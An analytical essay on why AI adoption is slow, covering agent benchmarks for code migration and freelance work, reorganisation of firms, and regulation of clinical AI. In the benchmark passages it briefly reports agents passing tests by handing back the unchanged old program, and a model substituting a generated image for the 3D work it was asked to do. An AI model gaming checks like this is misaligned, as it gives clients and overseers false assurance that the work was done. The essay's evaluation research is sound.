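A firm that has lost track of what its old software does also has to work out what the new code must preserve. *Req2Rust* (2026) presents a system that records these requirements before translating C++ to Rust, then uses several kinds of check to correct the result. It raised the share of tests passed from 45.4 to 87.9 percent on modules of OpenHarmony, an operating system that Huawei started, and from 69.5 to 91.9 percent on a more general set of projects. An insurer could not use a claims program that failed one test in eight, but its programmers might find it a useful starting point. The paper also warns that requirements nobody tested or wrote down can remain hidden even when the new program runs.

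### Agents working without a supervisor

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do such work without human help. Agents were asked to move each of 20 widely used open-source programs to a different technology, for example from the language C to Rust. An agent had between 6 and 30 hours. Eight models, half of them at several settings, made 520 attempts in all.

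| Requirement | Attempts that still qualified |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 520 |
| Really replaced the old technology | 340 |
| Also passed every fixed test | 88 |
| Also survived a search for hidden differences | 28 |

The first requirement after the start is needed because 30 attempts passed every test without completing the migration. The tests compare the new program with the old one, so an agent that returns the old program unchanged passes them all, and a firm that judged the work only by its tests would have paid for a migration that wasn't done.

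Of the 252 attempts that replaced the old technology but did not pass every test, about 110 passed at least 99 percent of them. In one case, four models each failed a single check out of 21,769 because their new version of a website left visitors at a slightly different address, which would have broken every bookmark and shared link. Agents did worst at moving programs to a new language, where only 4 of 182 attempts met all the requirements. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall result, with 5 of its 20 attempts accepted at its best setting.

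Bun's port would probably have failed the same test, because one regression is enough to fail and Bun had at least 19. The judges also rejected several translations from C because they copied the old program statement by statement and so gained little of Rust's safety. Sumner deliberately asked for something close to a statement-by-statement copy so that his team could recognise the code and improve it later. He was there to fix the agents' mistakes, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what agents could deliver to someone who would not be there to fix them. A small clinic is closer to that situation than a firm with its own programmers, which is more like Sumner's.

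Agents did much better at finding faults than at avoiding them. In the final stage, six agents had an hour each to find something that the old program did and the new one didn't, and to prove it with a test anyone could run. They succeeded against 60 of the 88 attempts that had passed every fixed test. The median time to find a fault was 17 minutes. A firm could therefore use agents for much of its testing, provided it has a working old system for comparison. The insurer has no such system for settling claims. It can compare the agent's decisions with its staff's past decisions, but some of those were wrong.

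### Whole jobs

Epoch AI's page on the *Remote Labor Index* describes a broader test of 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture, data analysis and web software. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on the projects and were paid more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

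The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1 percent for Fable 5. Neither source includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best agents may do better by now.

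Failed attempts also cost money. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it always did, each acceptable result would cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, which is more than the average professional charged. A client would also have to work out which results were acceptable. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this with an agent that opened the files and judged them. The agent agreed with people about earlier models, which the researchers had used to calibrate it, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it.

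A checking agent can test a translated program by running the original and the translation and pointing to any difference, but it can't judge a bathroom design that way. Much integration work falls between these two cases. An agent can verify that a payment reached the right account, but it is harder to verify that a letter refusing a claim is fair and clear.

The freelance projects are only a rough guide to how well AI can do integration work. Many of the skills they require, such as video editing, are irrelevant to an insurer, and they omit much of what makes integration hard. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this test and two similar ones are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work. A freelancer receives a brief and the necessary files,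 whereas an engineer connecting an agent to a claims system often has to find out which files exist and who may share them.

OpenAI's own research work is closer in this respect, since its agents use the company's real systems. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that over half of the 4–8 hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. If agents need help at random and at a steady rate, and half of six-hour tasks need none, a 40-hour project would finish without help about 1 percent of the time (0.5^(40/6) ≈ 0.01). Real projects vary more, with some needing help constantly and others hardly at all, so the true figure is probably higher. But if one short answer every few hours is enough, one engineer can supervise many agents, as Sumner did. A firm without an engineer who can give those answers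 gets much less from the same agents.

### Why suppliers still send engineers

OpenAI, Anthropic and other suppliers send engineers to customers, and some have set up separate businesses to help firms deploy AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes how OpenAI's "Forward Deployed Engineers" worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on software that gives personalised advice about applying pesticide. Narayanan and Kapoor see such work as a sign that AI companies are reluctantly coming to accept that they must help customers adopt AI and cannot count on more powerful models to remove the barriers.

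AI suppliers have several reasons to send a person to help a customer with integration. A farmer may tell a visitor why he ignores the official advice for one wet field, and no agent can look that up. Many customers also have nobody who knows what the latest models can do. The supplier learns which products to build next. It also has a commercial reason, because a customer that has finished integration will buy more tokens every month. Detroit Edison had a similar reason for lending manufacturers motors and engineers in 1905.

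AI suppliers still send engineers to connect customers, which is fairly good evidence that agents cannot yet do all of this work alone, since the suppliers have the best agents and every reason to use them in place of expensive staff. But it is weak evidence of how much human work remains. A supplier would still be sending an engineer even if one engineer with a team of agents could now do in a month what ten consultants used to do in a year. Comparing the engineer-hours needed to connect customers of similar size from one year to the next would be much more informative.

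As long as customers need these engineers, the number of engineers limits how fast AI can spread. If a supplier has 500 of them and each can connect four customers a year, it can connect 2,000 customers a year. At that rate, it would take ten years to reach the approximately 20,000 American firms with at least 500 employees, and smaller firms would wait longer. The supplier would most likely begin with the customers who spend most. But if agents let each engineer connect twice as many customers each year as the year before, the supplier would reach all 20,000 firms during the fourth year.

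### When approval takes four months

Suppose a project needs eight months of technical work followed by four months of approval, and agents make the technical work ten times faster.

| | Technical work | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Technical work ten times faster | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Technical work instant | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Technical work ten times faster, approval twice as fast | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |

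The project takes 4.8 months, not 1.2, because approval is no faster than before, as with the new drug. Improving the agents further can save at most another 0.8 months, whereas halving the approval time would save two.

The same arithmetic applies to the gap between fields. Suppose a shop and a hospital each need eight months of technical work, but approval takes one month at the shop and 12 at the hospital. Without agents, they finish after 9 and 20 months. With agents that do the technical work ten times faster, they finish after 1.8 and 12.8 months, so the hospital is still 11 months behind. Now suppose approval takes 4 months in both places, but technical work takes 4 months at the shop and 24 at the hospital because the hospital's records are older. The agents then cut the gap from 20 months to 2. Agents that do integration work therefore narrow the gap between fields when it comes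 from differences in software, but hardly change it when it comes from differences in approvals.

Agents can shorten part of the approval process by assembling test results, drafting a security report and answering a committee's questions the same day. But they can also lengthen the queue. If a committee can examine two projects a month and agents enable staff to submit five, 36 projects will be waiting after a year, and the newest will wait 18 months. The firm could add reviewers, approve minor projects automatically or use agents to discard weak proposals, though each option means changing who is allowed to decide.

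### An agent compared with a new employee

Byrnes's immigrant argument was about an AI that does not exist yet, but it is also useful for assessing today's agents. The engineer from Lagos who joined a toolmaker in Stuttgart fitted in without anyone redesigning the firm around her. Today's agents have some advantages over her but lack several things that made her easy to take on.

An agent reads faster than a person can. The Bun agents processed 5.9 billion tokens of new input, not counting text the system had stored for reuse. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 150 years to read that much. This comparison overstates the advantage somewhat, because agents often reread the same file in a new session, while a person would remember it. Still, an agent can go through a firm's manuals and old code in an afternoon, which helps most with mapping records and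 moving old systems.

A firm can also copy an agent. Sumner had 64 running within days, faster than any employer could recruit and train 64 engineers. But copies tend to share their mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults, they will both miss only 4 percent if their errors are independent, but may both miss the full 20 percent if they are copies of one model and overlook the same things. Even different models can make the same mistake. In another of Hong and colleagues' tasks, five models each passed 380 of 381 checks and all failed the same one, leaving a software package with no description on its public page.

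AI models' record of learning on the job is more mixed than Patel's criticism implies. When Sumner saw agents undoing each other's work, he changed the written instructions, and every agent followed the new rule from then on. With 64 new employees, he would have had to tell all of them, and some would have forgotten. But Sumner noticed the problem and decided on the rule, whereas a good new engineer notices such problems herself, often before anyone else.

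She also has a legal identity, so she can sign a contract, hold a professional licence and be named in a lawsuit. An agent can do none of these, so a person or a company has to take legal responsibility for its work. In Bun's case, Sumner checked that the tests had really run, tried the program himself and then approved the merge.

Accountability affects everyday work as well. An engineer who handed back the old program and claimed to have migrated it would probably lose her job, and most engineers would not try it. A firm cannot discipline an agent comparably, so it has to check the agent's work. This takes little effort when a computer can run the checks. Otherwise it requires someone who understands the work, and in a hospital ward or a claims department that person usually already has a full-time job.

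## Retraining workers and reorganising firms

A firm that adopts AI has to teach its staff to use it, and usually has to reorganise their work. Suppose an insurer gives each of its claims clerks an AI assistant. Within a week, most of them can ask it to summarise a file or draft a letter. But if the clerks now prepare claims twice as fast, files pile up with the two managers who approve payments. The insurer has to decide whether clerks may approve small payments themselves, how many clerks it needs and what the others should do instead. Staff need much less training to use a tool that understands plain language than they did for earlier technologies, but the firm still has to make most of these decisions itself.

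### Learning to use the tool

Older office software worked only for people who had learned its commands. A clerk who wanted a spreadsheet to add up payments by region had to know which formula to type. Now she can tell an AI model what she wants, as she would tell a colleague, without taking a course first. If the result is wrong, she can ask the model why.

Workers have taken up generative AI quickly. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses American surveys to compare technologies by the number of years since their first usable product. (Both authors are affiliated with micro1, a company that recruits experts to train AI models.) In 1993, 16 years after the first mass-market personal computers, 46 percent of workers used a computer at work. By the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent used generative AI for their jobs, seven years after the early language model GPT-2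 and three and a half years after ChatGPT. Generative AI is easy to learn because it understands plain language, but the internet reached 42 percent in about six years without that advantage. Both spread mostly to people who already had computers, so not having to buy new equipment may explain as much of the speed as ease of learning does.

Learning to use AI well takes longer than starting to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it. The company did not limit how much AI its developers could use. The average developer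 made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started, and had doubled after about nine months. Developers also came to use AI far more heavily, with monthly spending per developer on one tool, Claude Code, rising from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026.

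It is unclear how much of the later gain came from learning, because AI models improved during the same months and productive developers may use AI more. Under stricter controls, the estimated gain at April 2026 levels of use was about 1.5 times. Two other methods estimated average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, but these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use. Even if learning explains all of the delay, nine months is far shorter than the decades factories took to adopt electric motors.

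### When one task is tied to many others

Some technologies raise output without any reorganisation. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which let people see better and have fewer accidents while working much as before. The paper instead groups generative AI with the electric dynamo, which benefited factories more once they changed their layout.

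Reorganisation can take a long time even when a machine automates only one task. In early telephone exchanges, operators connected each call by hand. Mechanical switches could do this from 1889, but AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why the change took almost 90 years.

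AT&T had plenty of capital and capable managers, made its own equipment and was already testing automatic switching in the 1900s. By the 1920s it was the country's largest employer and more than half of its workers were operators, so it also had a strong reason to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the company was slow to start because so much of its business depended on how operators worked. For example, an operator who connected a long-distance call also wrote the ticket used to bill for it. Switching by hand had shaped AT&T's equipment, prices, accounts and dealings with customers, so the company had to change all of these as well as adapt the machines to its business.

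After 1919, the main obstacle to automatic switching was that it did not pay everywhere. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, while one with 100,000 has about 5 billion. The cost of switching by hand therefore rose steeply with the size of the exchange, and machines saved much more money in large cities than in small towns. Many Americans lived in areas with small exchanges, which AT&T converted only as the technology improved and the towns grew.

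AT&T was also a regulated monopoly for most of this period, which could explain some of the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation gave the company a reason to buy machines, because it could use the investment to justify higher rates. This answers the worry about regulation well, but it doesn't show what a serious competitor would have forced AT&T to do. A small independent company had opened an automatic exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, 27 years before AT&T's first dial telephones.

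AI is likely to spread fastest in the many tasks that are easy to separate from the rest of a business, such as checking card payments for fraud. Farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions, because they could grow it much as they had grown the old kind. A robot waiter, by contrast, has to take orders, clear tables and bring the bill at the right moment, or the restaurant has to find another way to do these things. An insurer can easily separate summarising a letter from its other work, but settling a claim is harder to separate because it affects payments, repairs, customer complaints and the price of next year's policies.

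### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Reorganisation uses up working time long before it produces anything statisticians count. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, analyses the consequences. Suppose the insurer assigns 10 of its 100 clerks to design and test new procedures for two years, after which they go back to settling claims.

| | Clerks settling claims | Claims a day | Claims per employee |
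|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| During the redesign | 90 | 900 | 9 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 1,300 | 13 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises to 30 percent above its starting level, which gives the curve its J shape. Both changes are overstated. During the redesign, the department also produced new procedures, but official statistics count little of such work as output. Afterwards, the procedures help to settle claims as a machine would, but the statistics don't count them as capital. They took 20 person-years to create, so if they last five years, they account for 4 person-years of labour a year. Including that labour, the department uses 104 person-years to settle 1,300 claims a day, or 12.5 per person, so the true improvement is 25 percent.

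Measured productivity growth for a whole economy is also too low while firms are rapidly increasing their spending on procedures and training, and too high later, when that spending levels off and firms benefit from it.

But a fall in productivity does not mean that a rise will follow. The insurer's figures for the first two years will look the same whether its new procedures turn out to be useful or useless. Someone who expects AI to have a large effect can always say that the economy is still at the bottom of the J. To test this claim, economists would need to know how much time firms spend on redesign and whether those that spend more do better a few years later.

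AI could make the dip shorter and shallower by drafting procedures and testing them on old claims. But it can do less to settle a disagreement between two department heads over whose staff should handle the remaining cases.

### Where the extra code went

Software companies are the best place to look for reorganisation, since they began using AI agents early and keep detailed records. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

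The company responded mainly by giving the reviewing to AI as well. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also reviewed less carefully. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, and reviewers approved many others without comment.

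A firm can reorganise an important step within a year if AI can do that step too. It is less clear whether the firm did so safely. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and fixes soon after a change did not become unusually common. However, these measures would miss code that works now but becomes hard to maintain in two years.

Developers disagree about whether to drop human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM, which takes the first view, has instructed its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

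Developers who adopted AI made 44 percent more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12 percent more in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. This is some evidence that old software can hold back a firm that has reorganised much of its work, although newer repositories also use more modern programming tools.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at a later stage, when software reaches its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of AI tool recorded 180 percent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases.

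Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still have to do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. Suppose that the code and the human work matter equally at first, and that the human work stays fixed while the amount of code rises *k* times. Output then rises to

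(½ × *k*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

times its old level. Twice as much code gives 21 percent more output, ten times as much gives 26 percent, and further increases add almost nothing. Improving the AI that writes code would then help much less than reorganising the later steps or giving AI some of them too.

Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and move people to the later stages of development. The GitHub study did not test whether this works. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of their reorganisation would show up. Demirer and colleagues did have data from inside a company, but they counted pull requests, not products or sales.

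### What profits and payrolls can show

If reorganisation is the main thing holding AI back, many firms should be using it widely with little effect on their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this pattern in a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their companies were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies, the figure stayed at 22 percent. Eighty percent of all respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their company's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before.

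The J-curve could explain these results, but so could savings that are too small or scattered to ever affect profits. A question about whether AI has had any effect on profits would also miss any increase in that effect at companies that already had one. However, the share of respondents who reported a significant impact and credited AI with at least 5 percent of earnings also held steady, at about 6 percent.

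This small group was more likely than others to redesign work around AI instead of adding AI to existing procedures. McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns. Its survey does not show whether the redesigns came before the profits, and well-run companies may be good at both redesigning work and making money. The survey suggests that companies change their workforces more slowly than they expect. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce staff numbers over the following year, about twice the share who later reported that it had.

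Payroll records are more reliable than managers' impressions, but they show less about how firms work. In a Danish study summarised by Esposito and Zhang, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ruled out effects of more than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI chatbots. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, applied the same method to data from workers' profiles and estimated a relative fall of 20 percent by August 2026.

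Esposito and Zhang also examined 72 American industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries whose work is more exposed to language models had not lost significantly more jobs at existing workplaces than others in the same sector, nor gained significantly more at new ones. This is compatible with a fall in young workers' employment, because they are a small part of most industries' payrolls. A firm can hire fewer junior staff without reorganising anything else, so an early fall in their employment is weak evidence of reorganisation. Payroll data would also fail to show reorganisation at a firm that redesigned all of its work but kept all of its staff.

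### Starting again with a new firm

Old firms may not have to reorganise if new ones take their place. A company founded in 2026 can plan its jobs and records around AI from the beginning, much as the telephone company in La Porte could start with automatic switching.

New firms can come to provide a large share of jobs within two decades. Using Census data, Esposito and Zhang calculate that firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later provided 42 percent of American payroll jobs by 1998. Over that period, jobs at older firms fell by 5.7 million, while jobs at newer firms rose by 43 million.

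But those figures also show that this route can be slow. If older firms' share of jobs had kept shrinking at the same rate, newer firms would have needed about 25 years to reach half of all jobs. The count also includes every restaurant and hairdresser that opened in those years, so computers didn't cause all of the shift, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge. Job counts may, however, understate the influence of firms built around AI, since an insurer with 20 employees could take many customers from one with 500.

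Early evidence suggests that AI is encouraging people to start firms. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI can do more of the work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School trained a randomly chosen group of early-stage startups to use AI. Those startups earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The gain may be small in absolute terms, because young firms often have little revenue, but random selection makes the comparison unusually reliable. The result also suggests that even new firms, which have no old habits to give up, have to learn how to organise themselves around AI.

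In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, new firms may come late because they have to finish a product and find buyers, while existing firms already have customers and can use AI to serve them with fewer hours of work. A sudden 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours in the model by 4.6 percent at once, and hours take about three years to recover. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent, because new products and growing sales add nearly as many hours as AI saves.

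The payroll data rule out a sudden fall of that size, but Esposito and Zhang concede that a gradual one looks the same as no effect. They took the seven-year pace from surveys of AI use, and their model assumes that existing firms can start using AI without paying for integration. The model therefore cannot show whether reorganisation is what slows AI's spread. Micro1 also benefits from the idea that AI creates paid work, which is a stronger reason to be cautious about the model than about the Census figures.

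New firms' chances depend heavily on how often customers are willing to switch. Suppose that a tenth of an industry's customers look for a new supplier each year and that firms built around AI win half of them. After ten years, old firms will still have 60 percent of their customers. If half of all customers look for a new supplier each year and AI firms still win half of them, old firms will have only 6 percent left after the same period.

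Cheaper software does not necessarily make customers easier to win. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps grew overall, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not. An insurance customer also wants to know that the company will pay a claim years from now, and a new insurer has no record of paying claims. Established insurers may have contracts with the brokers who sell most policies. They can also buy a successful newcomer or copy how it works, as British factories learned from American ones.

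New firms can therefore make up for slow reorganisation at existing ones only where customers are able to switch to them. A small business can change its accounting software in a month, but patients in a town with one hospital may have nowhere else to go. Like the bold adopters in Alexander's argument, new firms could widen the gap between fields in how fast they adopt AI.

### When AI takes over a whole job

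If an AI agent can settle claims without a clerk, the insurer no longer needs to train the clerk to use it, but she may still need training to find other work. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross studied how young women fared when American cities switched to dial telephones. Later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew. But women who were already telephone operators were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working. Retraining is difficult to plan because nobody knows which skills will last. Tawil notes that the benefits of one large American programme faded over time, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete.

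The insurer still has to reorganise once the clerk is gone. She may have warned colleagues when the wording of a policy kept causing disputes, or recognised a garage that inflated its bills. As Mollick points out, such habits are often unwritten, so the insurer may not notice them until they stop. It also used to promote experienced clerks to claims manager, and now has to find managers who learned the work some other way. When the AI agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer will want to speak to someone with the authority to change the decision.

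## Regulation, licensing and liability

An insurer can decide who may overrule its AI agent, but in some fields the law decides. A shop can let a model write its product descriptions without asking anyone, while a hospital that wants to install an automatic alarm may need software that a federal agency has authorised. Such rules may explain why a shop benefits from AI years before a hospital does.

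Four kinds of rule matter most. Regulators must approve some products before anyone can sell them. Licensing laws reserve certain acts, such as prescribing drugs, for certain people. Liability law determines who pays for mistakes. Procurement rules limit what an organisation can buy. For example, American federal agencies generally need their cloud software to have a security authorisation that private firms don't need. The table gives some typical American cases.

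| Use of AI | Product approval | Licensed person | Possible harm | Limits on buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a shop's product descriptions | None | None | A refund | None |
| Drafting a contract | None | Lawyer | A client's financial loss | Clients may restrict use of their files |
| Warning nurses of sepsis | Federal | Doctor or nurse | A death | Privacy contract, hospital committee |
| Driving a taxi | State permits, in some states | None in the car | A death | None for passengers |

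### What a sepsis alarm must pass

A company that builds software to read hospital records and sound an alarm when a patient may have sepsis must first find out whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will treat the software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that helps with clinical decisions if it meets four conditions, which two FDA officials explain in a presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must make recommendations to a health professional without directing her decision, and she must be able to check the reasons for them so that she relies mainly on her own judgement.

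The alarm fails the last two conditions, because it announces a specific danger and calls for urgent action. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and the FDA thinks this is more likely when they have no time to consider anything else. Small changes can also bring other software under the agency's oversight.

| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate | Change that brings it under oversight |
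|---|---|
| Predicts heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts it for the next 24 hours |
| Proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Recommends care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for acute pain after an injury |

In all three cases on the left, a doctor reviews a single recommendation. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave only one recommendation counted as a medical device. The agency relaxed this policy in January 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026). It now doesn't enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. A regulator can therefore remove a delay for some products in a day, without any improvement in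 AI.

The company with the sepsis alarm still needs permission to sell it. Most device makers get clearance by showing that their product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. If no similar product exists, a device of low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review, while the riskiest devices need full approval. The FDA aims to decide ordinary clearances within 90 days and De Novo requests within 150, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. Preparing the evidence can take much longer, since the company should test the alarm at hospitals whose records it did not use in training. In April 2024 the FDA authorised one such product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through De Novo review.

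After authorisation, the company must report serious failures. It must also ask for a new review before making significant changes, unless the FDA has already accepted a plan for them. It can't switch to a better model by changing one line of text, as the insurer did. This process slows products down but doesn't keep them all out. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology.

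A hospital with an authorised product may still be unable to charge for using it. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, proposed its first separate payment category for clinical software. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that 21 billing codes would move to the new category in 2027. One of them covers software that looks for diabetic eye disease. Medicare usually pays for each service, but most of the cost of clinical AI comes before anyone uses it. Paying per use could therefore encourage hospitals to run the software more often than patients need.

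### What a doctor with a chatbot can skip

A doctor on the same ward can type a patient's temperature, pulse and test results into a general chatbot and ask whether to worry about sepsis. The FDA does not have to approve the chatbot first. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, and the supplier of a general chatbot does not sell it as a sepsis detector. *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), from the digital-health site Wireless Life Sciences, also notes that the agency's guidance does not regulate clinical practice.

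The rules that remain apply mostly to the doctor. She needs a licence, her patient can sue her, and she must not give identifiable records to a supplier that has no privacy contract with the hospital. If she follows these rules, she can use a new model the day it comes out.

A doctor can use a chatbot only for patients she thinks to ask about, whereas an alarm is valuable because it monitors patients nobody is worried about. Device rules therefore delay the alarm, which needs the least human attention, but barely delay the chatbot, which needs a doctor's time for every patient.

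A lawyer can likewise draft a court filing with a chatbot, but she is responsible for what she signs. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge said there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

### Sepsis tools and surveys of doctors

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis tool, without FDA clearance, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. In about 38,000 hospital stays, the tool raised an alert in 6,971 and caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, so only about one in eight patients it flagged had sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool as evidence that safety concerns slow AI down wherever errors are serious. Results like these do give regulators and hospitals a good reason to be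 slow, but the tool is a poor example of slow uptake because neither had held it back.

Alexander replies that doctors and lawyers use chatbots without waiting for their institutions. The surveys AI Futures Project cites for this are weaker evidence than they appear. The finding that 76 percent of doctors used chatbots in clinical decisions seems to come from a 2024 poll of 107 doctors by the news outlet Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. Doctors who answer online polls about AI may well be keener on it than their colleagues. The reported rise in AI use from 19 to 79 percent among legal professionals comes from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms. The American Bar Association found a smaller rise among lawyers over the same period, from 11 to 30 percent.

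In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey that found most doctors used AI in 2024, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023. They add that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk fields, and that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device rules discourage doctors from handing their decisions over to AI.

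These figures are now two years old. In a 2025 survey of clinicians in more than 100 countries, the publisher Elsevier found that 48 percent had used AI for work, up from 26 percent a year earlier. That question also covered every kind of use, so it doesn't measure how many doctors now consult a chatbot about decisions. That share is probably well above 12 percent, given how fast general use has grown.

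Even if Alexander's figures were exactly right, they would describe advice that a licensed person accepts or rejects. He has good reason to think such advice can spread without institutional approval, but his surveys don't show how quickly AI will be allowed to act alone, for example by writing prescriptions that no doctor reads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to matter most when AI acts alone.

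### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has gone furthest in testing such prescriptions. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company testing an AI product, usually for one to three years. In January 2026 it announced that an AI agent from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company kept to its contract. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow these renewals either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

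Doctronic's AI agent in Utah can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, and it cannot handle controlled drugs or change a treatment. The plan was for doctors to check every request at first and only a sample later. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still checking every request seven months after the partnership began. The agent was therefore in much the same legal position as the doctor's chatbot, because a licensed person had to authorise each renewal.

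In the results from the first five months, the agent recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and referred the other 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the 72 recommendations agreed with about 66, and a second doctor reviewed the rest. That left about two for which neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information available. The reviewers thought about nine of the 28 referrals were too cautious. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

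The largest savings would come from checking fewer requests. Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to renew a prescription herself and two minutes to check the agent's work. If she checks every request, she can handle two and a half times as many as she could without the agent. If she checks one in ten, she spends an average of 12 seconds per request and can handle 25 times as many. As long as she had to check every request, a better model would add little to the number she could handle.

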